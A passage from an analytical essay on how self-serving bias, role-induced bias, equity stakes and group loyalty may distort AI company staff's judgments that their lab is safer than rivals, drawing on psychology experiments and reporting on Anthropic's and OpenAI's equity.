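In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Knowing one's role early again made settlement less likely, but the effect was much smaller, and in their Bayesian analysis they assigned most of the credibility to there being no effect. They still judged the replication a success. The original drop from 28 percent to 6 percent therefore probably overstates how much the timing matters.

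The difference between the two sides' predictions has held up better. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) used a classroom exercise that randomly assigned 391 law students to represent the government, represent the accused trader or play a justice in an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. Afterwards, over 50 percent of the government's lawyers predicted that the government would win, compared with less than 20 percent of the trader's lawyers, with the justices in between. Most students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Some students' surveys began with a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as a "neutral, sober observer", but this made no detectable difference.

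Professional experience may not help much either. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of about 2,000 California civil trials in which litigants and their lawyers had often turned down settlement offers better than what they later got in court. Neither the lawyers' years of practice nor the ranking of their law schools affected the error rate. Babcock and colleagues suggest this is because litigants who lose can blame an unfair judge, so it may take many defeats before they suspect their own judgment. AI developers don't have a judge's award to compare with their estimates.

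The students' bias would be large enough to matter in the opening example. If the two sides contributed equally to the 1993 gap, each was off by about a quarter of the judge's award. Suppose a company's true risk is 16 percent and its rival's is 20, so the company is safer by four points, one fewer than the five it needs to justify taking part. If its staff underestimate their own risk by a quarter and overestimate the rival's by a quarter, they see 12 percent against 25, a margin of thirteen points. Nobody knows whether estimates of AI risk are as biased as estimates of damages, but there is less to constrain estimates of AI risk.

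### Winning on your own definition

Even people who agree on all the facts can disagree about what counts as fair, and they tend to pick the standard that suits them. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by David Messick and Keith Sentis in which participants decided how much a person should get for working ten hours if another person got $25 for working seven. Participants who were told to think of themselves as the ten-hour worker said $35.24 on average, and those in the seven-hour role said $30.29. Paying both workers the same hourly rate would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, while paying both the same total would give $25. The ten-hour group's average was very close to the hourly rule, and the seven-hour group's was about halfway between the two. Both rules are respectable, so each group could favor itself without giving an answer that seemed shameful.

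David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg showed in 1989 that vague words make it easier for people to judge themselves favorably. Students rated themselves more favorably on traits that can mean many things, such as "sensitive", than on traits with a narrower meaning, such as "punctual". A student who listens well and a student who cries at films can each define "sensitive" in a way that makes them the more sensitive one. The more criteria people could use, the more favorably they rated themselves, and their ratings fell when they had to use somebody else's definition.

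People also sort examples in their own favor. In 1985, Messick and three colleagues asked people to list fair and unfair things that people do, beginning each sentence with "I" if they did the thing more than others and "They" if others did it more. Sentences about fair acts tended to start with "I", and those about unfair acts with "They". Brockman's email of January 2018 follows the same pattern, since he describes OpenAI's good example as a public service and DeepMind's as a tactic.

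"Responsible" is at least as vague as "sensitive". It can mean testing models thoroughly before release, keeping dangerous methods secret, sharing research openly, supporting good laws, or holding back from building the next system. The same act can also count for or against a company. If a lab keeps its methods to itself, its staff can call that security and its competitors can call it hoarding power. Backing a safety bill can look like accepting limits or trying to lock out smaller firms. Delaying a training run can look like restraint or like letting someone worse take the lead.

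With this many measures, most companies can find one on which they rank first. If five companies are ranked at random and independently on each of the five measures, a given company has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent, of ranking first on at least one. Its staff can then view it favorably without inventing anything, as long as they feel that this measure is the one that matters. That feeling may come naturally to people who joined the company because they cared about that measure.

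People have similar freedom in choosing whom to compare themselves with. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides argue from what "comparable" districts pay, and the districts the unions listed as comparable had higher salaries than those the boards listed. Since these were real negotiators, some may have given strategic answers they didn't believe. The staff of an AI company can likewise compare it with the most reckless lab instead of the labs it displaces.

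### More moral than average, and less biased

Most people rate themselves as better than average. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples with over 950,000 participants and found an effect of 0.78 standard deviations. If the differences between people's ratings of themselves and of the average peer follow a bell curve, about 78 percent of people rate themselves higher. The effect is larger for personality traits than for abilities. In 2021, Ignazio Ziano, Pui Yan Mok and Gilad Feldman successfully repeated a 1985 study that had found the effect to be especially strong for desirable traits that people feel they can control. Carefulness is one such trait.

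Zell and colleagues point out that people can all rate themselves too highly and still have their ratings fall in the right order. If every AI company overrated its own caution by the same amount, the most careful one would still give itself the highest score. But its estimate of r_own would be too low, and the lesser-evil argument depends on r_own as well as the ranking.

People seem especially prone to overrating their own morality. The psychologists Ben Tappin and Ryan McKay had 270 people rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits (British Psychological Society, 2016). Ten traits were moral, such as honesty, ten concerned sociability, and ten concerned competence and hard work. Some difference between the two ratings is reasonable, because people know much more about themselves than about a stranger. Tappin and McKay estimated that this could justify all of the difference for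 sociability, but that people's sense of moral superiority went well beyond what it could justify (Public Radio Tulsa, 2017). Almost everyone in the study overrated their own morality in this way.

In a later paper, Tappin and McKay tested whether people who feel morally superior behave better. They used games in which people could share money with a stranger or return money that a stranger had entrusted to them. Those who thought themselves more moral than others were no fairer and no more trustworthy.

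Another possibility is that people see themselves accurately but think too badly of others. KUNC's *Do You Suffer From Illusions of Moral Superiority* (2017) explains that trusting a dishonest person can do serious harm, so a habit of suspicion may be useful even if it makes people's judgments less accurate. Musk's rule about overestimating competitors follows similar logic. Overrating oneself and underrating others do the same harm to the lesser-evil argument, because it depends on the difference between r_rival and r_own. But the two errors call for different checks. An inspector who examines only the company's view of itself will miss an exaggerated view of the danger from its rivals.

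These studies are mostly about individuals comparing themselves with an anonymous average person, which limits how far they apply to AI companies. Mark Alicke and colleagues found in 1995 that the effect shrinks when people compare themselves with a particular person they have met. This may matter for researchers at frontier developers, who often have friends at rival companies or used to work there. Justin Kruger found in 1999 that people tend to rate themselves below average at hard things like juggling, apparently because they notice their own struggles and forget that everyone else struggles too. On this evidence, a lab that thinks mainly about how hard it is to control a superintelligence might even underrate itself, while a lab that thinks about its good intentions would overrate itself.

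Someone who knows all this might hope to correct for it. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found in 2002 that people rate themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American, their classmates or fellow travelers at an airport. When people who had just rated themselves better than average then read a description of that very bias, they tended to insist that their own ratings were accurate. Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated two of these experiments in 2021 with almost a thousand people and again found a large blind spot. The mock litigants had it too: Babcock and colleagues report that students who learned about self-serving bias expected it in the person across the table and thought themselves immune. Their predictions were as biased as before. (Listing the weaknesses of their own case did help.)

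A likely reason is that people judge others by what they do but look for bias in themselves by searching their thoughts. Motivated reasoning feels like ordinary reasoning, so they don't find any. An AI researcher who asks "Am I only saying this because I work here?" and honestly answers no has therefore learned very little about whether they are biased. The same is true of a critic who has built a career on opposing AI companies.

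### What rational people could believe

In 2011, the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra raised a good objection to much of this research by showing that most people can rate themselves above average even when everyone is perfectly rational.

Suppose there are 100 companies, half careful and half careless, and none knows at first which kind it is. In a given year, a careful company has a 10 percent chance of a serious accident and a careless one has a 40 percent chance. On average, 45 careful companies and 30 careless ones get through the year without an accident. Since 45 of these 75 are careful, each can conclude that it has a 60 percent chance of being in the better half. Three-quarters of the companies then rate themselves above average without any error in reasoning. The other 25 can each conclude that they have only a 20 percent chance of being careful, so the average across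 all 100 companies is still 50 percent.

That average gives a way to test for bias. Among rational people who start with the same beliefs, the average probability of being in the top *y* percent has to be *y* percent. If *x* percent think they have at least an even chance of being there, they alone bring the average to at least *x*/2 percent, so *x* can't be more than 2*y*. Zell and colleagues mention a survey in which 94 percent of the faculty at the University of Nebraska called themselves above-average teachers. If "above average" means the top half, the limit is 100 percent, so even that result could occur without bias. But in a College Board survey of about a million students, a quarter put themselves in the top 1 percent for getting along with others, and the limit for the top 1 percent is 2 percent.

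Being the most careful of five AI companies means being in the top 20 percent, so across many such industries, no more than 40 percent of companies could rationally give themselves at least a 50 percent chance of being the most careful. In a single industry of five, three companies might exceed that limit by bad luck, because each has private information that may mislead it. Most founders claimed to be better than one particular rival, which is harder to fault. Anthropic and OpenAI could each rationally think it was probably the more careful of the two, since each knows more about its own precautions.

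Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same beliefs can't keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge between them. Each should treat the other's opinion as evidence. Staff at AI companies know that their rivals think highly of themselves, but they don't appear to have moved toward even odds on whose company is the lesser evil. They may have started from different beliefs, or each side may think the other is biased, which would be reasonable if they were equally suspicious of themselves.

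Some experiments avoid the objection by design. Benoît and Dubra, with the psychologist Don Moore, ran two in 2015 whose results could not come from a rational population, and found that people do overrate themselves on easy quizzes. Tappin and McKay subtracted the part of people's self-ratings that limited knowledge could justify. The mock lawsuits avoid the problem most simply, because both sides read the same file and their randomly assigned roles give no information about who caused the accident. As Spamann puts it, when the two groups' predictions differ, at least one must be wrong. The saliva experiment is more open to challenge. Most people don't expect to have a dangerous deficiency, so the bad news was surprising as well as unwelcome, and it makes sense to double-check a surprising result.

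Experiments that assign roles at random prove that there is a bias, but not that wishing causes it. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because the bias persists after people have given up the role and no longer have any reason to favor its side. People may just prefer a coherent story, and a person who has built one for the plaintiff finds it hard to abandon. However, Engel and Glockner (2014), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, describe experiments in which people investigated a university cheating case for one side. Although told to be fair and objective, the participants came to want their side to win, and those who wanted it more were more biased.

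Both explanations could be partly right. But if arguing for a side is enough to bias a person's judgment, an AI company's staff would overrate the company even if none of them owned shares in it.

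## Equity and other financial interests

Almost everyone at Anthropic owns shares or rights to them, and the shares have had a daily market price since November 2026. This stake can change what people do, as when a manager knows that a release should wait but approves it because delay would cost money. It can also change what people believe, so that the manager sincerely concludes that the release is safe. A manager whose belief has shifted doesn't feel tempted, and so sees no reason to resist or to ask a colleague to decide.

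### Paying people to want an answer

In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tested whether accountants' private judgments favor their clients. Participants read the same information about a fictional company for sale and played the buyer, the seller, or an accountant working for one of them. The accountants valued the company for their client, then privately estimated its true worth. They were paid more the closer this private estimate came to the view of impartial experts, but it still favored the client. In an early version of the experiment, which Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein described in 2002, the sellers' accountants gave private estimates about 30 percent higher on average than those of the buyers' accountants.

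If the accountants had only been trying to please their clients, their private estimates should have moved back toward the middle. They didn't, so the researchers concluded that the accountants believed their own figures. (Real auditors, whose clients pay them, face the same problem.)

But these participants had a side to support as well as money to earn. In *Wishful Thinking* (2011), the economist Guy Mayraz tested the effect of a financial interest when people had no client or side to support. Participants studied charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price. Mayraz told some that they were farmers, who would earn more if the price turned out high, and others that they were bakers, who would earn more if it turned out low. Everyone also earned a bonus for accuracy. The farmers predicted higher prices than the bakers did, and raising the accuracy bonus didn't shrink the difference.

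Not every experiment finds this bias. Kai Barron reported in 2021 that people responded about equally to good and bad news about their own earnings, and on average came close to what probability theory prescribes. However, Barron's participants received signals with known probabilities, which left little to interpret. Price charts leave much more room for interpretation, as do estimates of AI risk.

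### Land, stocks and forecasts

In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied privately owned wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires, believing it belonged to the state. The province later passed a law to buy out the owners and give the squatters legal titles. Some owners accepted the compensation while others fought it in court for years, so whether a family got a title depended on whose land it had happened to settle on. Rafael Di Tella, Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky surveyed the families and reported in 2007 that those with titles scored 20 percent higher on an index of pro-market beliefs, such as the belief that people can succeed on their own. The titled families' views were about as pro-market as those of the general population of Buenos Aires, though the families were much poorer.

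Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo recruited over 1,300 likely voters, gave a random selection of them Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth roughly $50 to $100, and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. They reported in 2019 that the traders became about four to six percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. The sums were far too small to give anyone a selfish reason to change their vote. Trading apparently made people more aware of what conflict costs the economy.

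Both studies show that a stake can change people's beliefs, but not that the new beliefs are less accurate. The change isn't obviously a bias, because the traders and the squatters with titles may have learned something true.

Google employees traded in internal prediction markets on questions such as whether a product would launch on time, and the prices served as forecasts. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015) compared forecasts from such markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed company with what happened. The markets' mean squared error was up to 25 percent lower than that of the companies' experts, but Google's markets were too optimistic about outcomes that would be good for Google. In an earlier paper with Justin Wolfers, covering roughly 1,500 traders, they found that this optimism was stronger on days when Google's shares were rising. Nobody assigned shares at random, so pride or good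 moods could explain this as well as financial interest could.

The optimism faded over time, partly because more experienced traders bet against it. Google's employees also soon found out whether the product had launched, whereas nobody gets that kind of feedback on an estimate of r_own.

### What staff and founders hold

Anthropic spent over $1.7 billion on its 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026, and $1.1 billion of that, almost two-thirds, was equity, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*.

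That figure leaves out how much older grants have grown in value. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) counts options to buy 1.77 billion shares at an average of $2.91 each, plus restricted stock units for 1.03 billion shares, which people receive only after working for a set time. At the offer price of $83 a share, the total is about $43.9 million per employee, before taxes and the cost of exercising the options. The stock units, worth about $85 billion, had not yet vested, so employees who quit would generally lose them.

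Individual holdings vary widely around the average. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million, while almost half the staff hold less. Still, a 1 percent fall in the share price reduces the value of the whole pool by $2.3 billion, more than Anthropic spent on all its staff in the third quarter.

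Self-preservation alone does little to offset these financial incentives, even though a catastrophe would kill the shareholders too. Suppose that releasing a model on time adds 1 percent to the share price and 0.1 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies (both numbers are invented). The average employee would gain $439,000. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so by that measure the added risk to the employee's own life is equivalent to losing 0.001 × $13 million, or $13,000. Even someone who valued their life ten times as highly would gain more than they lost. Most people also care about the other eight billion, which this calculation leaves out.

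Staff can reduce their stakes only gradually. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading and can sell another 35 percent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The seven founders held about 240 million shares each before the listing, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that each sold about 3.4 million of them for $280 million. Those shares were only 1.4 percent of a founder's holding.

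The founders have also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. About half of the staff are in a separate donation program, in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for each share they pledge. Dario Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into charitable funds, where he can vote them but no longer owns them. The transfer is much stronger evidence of intent than a pledge, though it covers only about 2 percent of his shares.

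OpenAI's staff have large stakes in the company. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that their stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million a person that year. In October 2025, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI.

Companies can also use equity to silence people after they leave. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85 percent of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the story came out, and Kokotajlo kept the equity.

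### Joe Carlsmith takes the equity

Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying how AI might destroy humanity, before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives the double-digit risk described earlier, along with his judgment that Anthropic is net positive. From that risk, he concludes that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing or contributing to human extinction, and he thinks everyone who works there should "face this fact directly". He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

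He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may otherwise do so. He also describes a bad version of that argument, in which people add that they want "to be part of the action". He doesn't base his decision entirely on Anthropic being good for the world, because a person can do good work at a harmful institution.

He discusses equity as something that might change his mind for bad reasons, since it could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt Anthropic commercially. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but recognized "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". This risk matters for his broader case because he thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite the commercial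 pressure. He is also wary of arguments for the company that depend on it making crippling commercial sacrifices.

A reader whom Carlsmith addresses as Adam asked him why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Adam argued that someone whose work might reveal that a model is unsafe shouldn't stand to lose huge sums by saying so.

An Anthropic employee defended holding equity in the company. They had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of their equity, and couldn't recall ever thinking about its value when arguing for something that would cost the company money. They thought that friends, colleagues and even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco distorted people's views far more. They also argued that giving up their own shares would hardly help, because other employees would donate to similar causes, so someone who cares about those causes would still have "99% as much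 of an altruistic incentive" to want Anthropic to succeed.

Another commenter answered that not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no influence, which fits the research on people's blindness to their own biases. The 99 percent argument may well be right about altruistic motives. But Jha and Shayo's voters also had far more at stake in peace than $100 of stock, and the stock still changed their views. A small personal holding can apparently influence people more than its share of what they care about would suggest.

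Others asked how a shareholder's warnings would sound. A safety researcher with equity could be more persuasive to colleagues by telling them that a delay would lower the value of everyone's shares, including the researcher's own. Outsiders might not find the researcher more persuasive, because many of them believe that talk of extinction is good for business.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He accepted the equity anyway, at least for the time being, partly because he could do good by donating it and partly because he wanted freedom, security and money for his family. He said he would reconsider as his role changed. He deserves credit for his candor, but the conflict could still bias his later judgments of Anthropic.

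### Holden Karnofsky and Jacob Coxon

A person can have a financial interest in a company through a spouse. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In 2024 he left to study which AI capabilities would be dangerous enough to call for new protections or a pause. When he announced the move, a reader suggested that he might be among the ten people who would lose the most money if AI development paused.

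Karnofsky (2024), in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, replied that his wife wasn't planning to sell all her equity. He said the decision was hers, the shares carried important voting rights, and he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company his wife ran even if she owned none of it. He also said he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and he thought almost everything he advocated would, if it had any effect, lower the equity's value. He said readers would have to decide how much weight to give his conflict of interest.

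He was right that selling wouldn't have made him impartial, but it would have removed a large part of the conflict. Amodei's holding before the listing was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If a pause halved the share price, she would lose $10 billion, or $2 billion if she had already given 80 percent away. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei's total includes about 264,500 options and stock units held by her spouse, worth up to $22 million at the offer price.

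The argument about voting rights also looks weaker now. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share with no economic value gives the founders' company 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. The founders could therefore apparently sell most of their ordinary shares without losing control.

Coxon's case is the opposite. He left Anthropic in September 2026, about two months before the listing and before his equity there had vested, while he still held equity in OpenAI. Forfeiting the Anthropic equity makes his criticism of the company a costly signal, though its strength depends on how much he gave up. His criticism of OpenAI went against the financial interest he still had. If he had wanted to help OpenAI's shareholders by hurting Anthropic, he would have done better not to criticize OpenAI.

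### Disclosure

Karnofsky disclosed the stake and let readers adjust for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how well this works. Participants saw jars of coins briefly and from a distance, then estimated their value with help from advisers who had looked more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

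| What the adviser earned more for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4.00. The people they advised discounted the advice by only $2.67 more than before, so their estimates were higher than they would have been without the disclosure, and they earned less for accuracy. Some advisers may have felt that a fair warning entitled them to exaggerate, and others may have exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted.

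Later studies had mixed results. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found the effect again in 2011. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters didn't find it in their 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in 2009 that disclosure could improve advice if the people receiving it could punish a dishonest adviser. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict often avoided it when they would have to disclose it.

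The last result is the most promising for AI companies, because safety staff could in principle turn down equity. If a company published the holdings of everyone who signs off on a model's release, some of them might prefer to hold none. But readers still wouldn't know how much to discount a favorable judgment. For example, they could know that an Anthropic researcher holds $10 million in shares without knowing whether the researcher's estimate of 10 percent for r_own should be 11 or 20.

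### Removing the stake

Divestment, or selling the stake, goes further. The table shows who would lose money if a cautious decision lowered the share price by 10 percent, using the example of a founder with 240 million shares at $83.

| What the founder does beforehand | Founder's loss | Charities' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.99 billion | 0 |
| Sells 1.4 percent, as at the listing | $1.96 billion | 0 |
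| Gives 80 percent to charities that keep the shares | $0.40 billion | $1.59 billion |
| Gives 80 percent to charities that sell at once | $0.40 billion | 0 |
| Sells everything | 0 | 0 |

Giving shares to charity removes much of a founder's personal stake, but if the charities keep the shares, the founder still has a reason to want the price to rise. A founder who thinks the money will save lives can see a higher share price as a moral good, and may be less suspicious of wanting it for that reason than out of greed. Donations would do more to reduce bias if the charities sold the shares quickly.

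Pledging equity to charity makes an employee less selfish but not a more neutral judge of Anthropic, and the company's matching program can even increase the amount at stake. Suppose an employee has $10 million in equity and pledges half, with a three-for-one match. They keep $5 million, and charities stand to receive $20 million. Before the pledge, a 10 percent fall in the share price would have cost the employee $1 million. Afterwards, the same fall would cost them $500,000 and the charities $2 million.

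Paying employees in cash would stop them from building up new stakes in the company. Anthropic could probably afford this, since its equity expense in the third quarter was $1.1 billion and it has $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Carlsmith considers several versions. If only safety staff received cash, at the same total value, the people judging the risk would have less reason to play it down. If they gave up their equity, safety work would pay much less than making models more capable, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid work. In either case, a well-paid employee could still fear losing their salary if they made trouble.

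A company could also pay employees in shares of a fund covering the whole AI industry. They would then gain little by thinking badly of rivals, which would reduce the bias in r_rival, but they would still lose money if governments paused AI development at every company. Carlsmith's own AI-related investments have the same drawback.

Recusal lets people keep a financial stake but removes them from decisions that affect it. US law generally bars federal officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. This works in a government agency because a colleague without the investment can step in. At Anthropic, nearly every employee has a stake in the company. If all of them recused themselves from deciding whether to release the next model, few people who understood it would be left to decide.

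Anthropic has tried to solve this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees, whom the prospectus calls "financially disinterested", own no shares and can generally appoint a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and they have the largest personal interest in the share price.

None of these remedies removes a belief that someone has already formed. An employee who sold every share tomorrow would keep the arguments they had collected as a shareholder, just as Spamann's law students stayed biased after they stopped being advocates.

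### Did the belief come before the stake?

Many people at these companies can reasonably reply that they believed the lesser-evil argument before they had a financial stake in it. Amodei was worried about superintelligence in 2013, long before Anthropic existed. Carlsmith published his main views on AI while he worked for a grant-maker. Companies also hire selectively, so their staff would tend to believe in the mission even if equity had no effect on their beliefs.

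This reply shows that equity didn't create the original belief, but it could still keep people from giving it up. The evidence about Anthropic in 2026 is very different from that in 2021, because the company is much bigger and closer to the frontier, and it has dropped its promise to pause. A founder who judged in 2021 that the company would make the world safer has had many occasions to reconsider, each with more money at stake. Brockman and Sutskever admitted in 2017 that the prospect of a financial return had affected their decisions about OpenAI, though they had hardly joined for the money.

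To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know what people believed before they had a stake, and compare people whose stakes differ by chance. Anthropic's rising valuation creates some of these differences. Suppose the company offers two similar engineers $1 million each in stock, one shortly before a funding round that triples the share price and the other shortly after. The first gets three times as many shares. If both estimated r_own at 15 percent when they were hired, and after the same bad test result the first raises the estimate to 16 percent and the second to 19, the larger stake may be holding the first estimate down. The same pattern across a few hundred pairs would show that it does, though a single pair would not. If the gap never appeared, the employee who dismissed the effect of equity would have a much better case.

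Researchers would have to collect the answers anonymously, because staff might otherwise say what their employer wants to hear. They could also ask Anthropic employees who used to work at OpenAI to assess both companies, and check whether those who still hold OpenAI equity rate OpenAI more favorably than those who have sold their shares. This comparison would be weaker than the one based on hiring dates, because people may keep shares in a company because they already think well of it.

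Before any of his Anthropic equity had vested, Carlsmith wrote down his estimate of the risk, his doubts about the company and his view that it might one day have to drop out of the race. If his views of Anthropic become more favorable, outsiders can check whether he cites new evidence that would also persuade someone without shares.

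## Prestige, loyalty and the selection of believers

An Anthropic employee with no shares would still have colleagues they admire, a job that impresses people, and perhaps years of telling friends that the company does good. They would have a lot to lose by concluding that it does harm. A company can also fill up with believers without persuading anyone, because people who doubt it tend not to join, and some employees who begin to doubt it leave.

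### Taking sides over paintings

People will favor their own side even when the sides are arbitrary. In experiments that Tajfel, Billig and Bundy published with Claude Flament in 1971, boys of 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The researchers then put each boy in a group, supposedly because of his answers but really at random. No boy knew who else was in his group. Each then divided money between other anonymous boys and kept none himself.

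In one of these tasks, a boy could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other, or 7 to his own and 1 to the other, or choose something in between. The first option gives his own group the most and also has the highest total. But the clearest pattern in the boys' choices was a pull toward options like the second, which gave their own group less money but more than the other group.

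*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reviews later research on this finding. A 2025 study found the favoritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its size varied. A 2017 meta-analysis found that it is stronger when people think they chose their group, when they share a common fate with the other members, and when they see the other group as immoral. All three conditions apply to someone who chose Anthropic over OpenAI because they thought OpenAI was irresponsible.

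The boys were dividing money, and none of them had to conclude that Kandinsky's admirers were bad people. Their choices revealed a wish to come out ahead of the other group, which can drive motivated reasoning. That wish concerns the difference between two groups, as does a lesser-evil judgment.

### Wanting the group to be good

People care most about their group being morally better than others. In *Group virtue* (2007), Leach, Ellemers and Barreto asked people what mattered to them about their own groups, and morality ranked above competence and sociability. Because people might say this just to look good, the researchers also had them rate the traits of groups such as their family, university or home town. The more strongly people identified with a group, the more honest and trustworthy they said it was. Identification was less strongly linked to how intelligent or friendly they rated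 the group.

In two further experiments, students read a supposed research report saying that their peers were either more or less honest in their academic work than students at a rival university. Students who read the flattering version felt prouder and described themselves as more similar to their group, while those who read the unflattering version felt more ashamed and distanced themselves from the group.

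Leach (2014), in *Are we good (enough)?*, infers that people will resist evidence against their group's morality because they have so much invested in it. A review he wrote with two colleagues found that even after genocides, people seldom admitted outright that their group had done wrong. They tended to call the acts justified, accidental or unforeseen, or to blame a lunatic fringe. But when researchers confronted Norwegians with their country's past discrimination against Roma people, those who worried most about the moral failing itself wanted to make amends, while those who worried most about international condemnation wanted to avoid the subject.

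This bias should affect some AI companies more than others. If an ordinary software company turns out to be no more ethical than its competitors, its staff lose little, because few joined for its ethics. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely over safety and trust, so many of Anthropic's staff see the moral comparison with OpenAI as a reason the company exists.

A moral mission can also make people work harder. Leach describes experiments in which members of a losing team were more willing to work for the team instead of for themselves when they believed their teammates thought this was the moral thing to do. Believing their teammates thought it was smart had less effect. If the same is true at an AI company, staff who think they are protecting the world may race harder than staff who think they are making money.

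### Bending rules for the company

Some employees lie to customers or shred documents to help their employer, even when this puts their own jobs at risk. Psychologists call this unethical pro-organizational behavior. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) expected to find more of it among employees who identify strongly with their organization. But in their two field studies, identification wasn't enough. According to BYU News' *Why employees do bad things for companies they love*, the employees most prone to it also believed strongly in reciprocity, the idea that you owe something to a company that treats you well.

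Employees who identify more strongly with their organization are somewhat more prone to behave unethically on its behalf. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2023) combined 31 samples with 8,861 people and found a correlation of 0.19. If both traits follow bell curves, about 56 percent of the half of employees who identify more strongly would be in the half more prone to this behavior, compared with 44 percent of the other employees. The link was stronger among men, and neither age nor years at the company made a significant difference.

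Self-interest may be a stronger motive than loyalty for unethical acts that benefit an employer. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024) reviewed the existing research and found that traits and attitudes associated with wanting to help the employer had an average correlation of 0.09 with such behavior, compared with 0.33 for those associated with self-interest. Someone who hides a defect for the company's sake may also be hoping for a promotion.

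Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, found less of this behavior among people who see being moral as central to who they are, and more among people with a sense of entitlement. A company that recruits mostly moral idealists might therefore have relatively little of it.

But a little dishonesty can mislead many employees, because they rely on each other for evidence. If one manager softens the summary of a worrying test, several hundred colleagues may read it and, through no fault of their own, conclude that r_own is low.

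### Arguing yourself into it

Many people at AI companies have to argue for their employer as part of their job. Researchers tell job candidates why they should choose Anthropic over OpenAI, lobbyists tell legislators why the company's bill is the responsible one, and executives give interviews. The mock lawsuits described earlier suggest that arguing for a side could change what these people believe, but most of the participants were students doing an exercise.

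Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied skilled debaters who chose to take part in international debating competitions. The organizers assign each team a side at random, so debaters know that being assigned a side is not evidence that it is right. Even so, their answers to factual questions shifted in favor of their side, and they grew more confident in its position. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), also reports that they became more willing to donate to causes that matched their side.

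The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but neither a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers nor an hour of hearing the other side's arguments eliminated them.

An earlier experiment by Schwardmann and van der Weele, which they described for the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2020), suggests that people fool themselves, even when this harms them, because it helps them persuade others. Participants took an intelligence test and bet money on how well they had done. Those who knew they could earn more by convincing others that they had done well became more confident of it themselves, and greater confidence made people more persuasive. An AI company's recruiter who sincerely believes the company is the safest will probably hire more people than one who privately has doubts.

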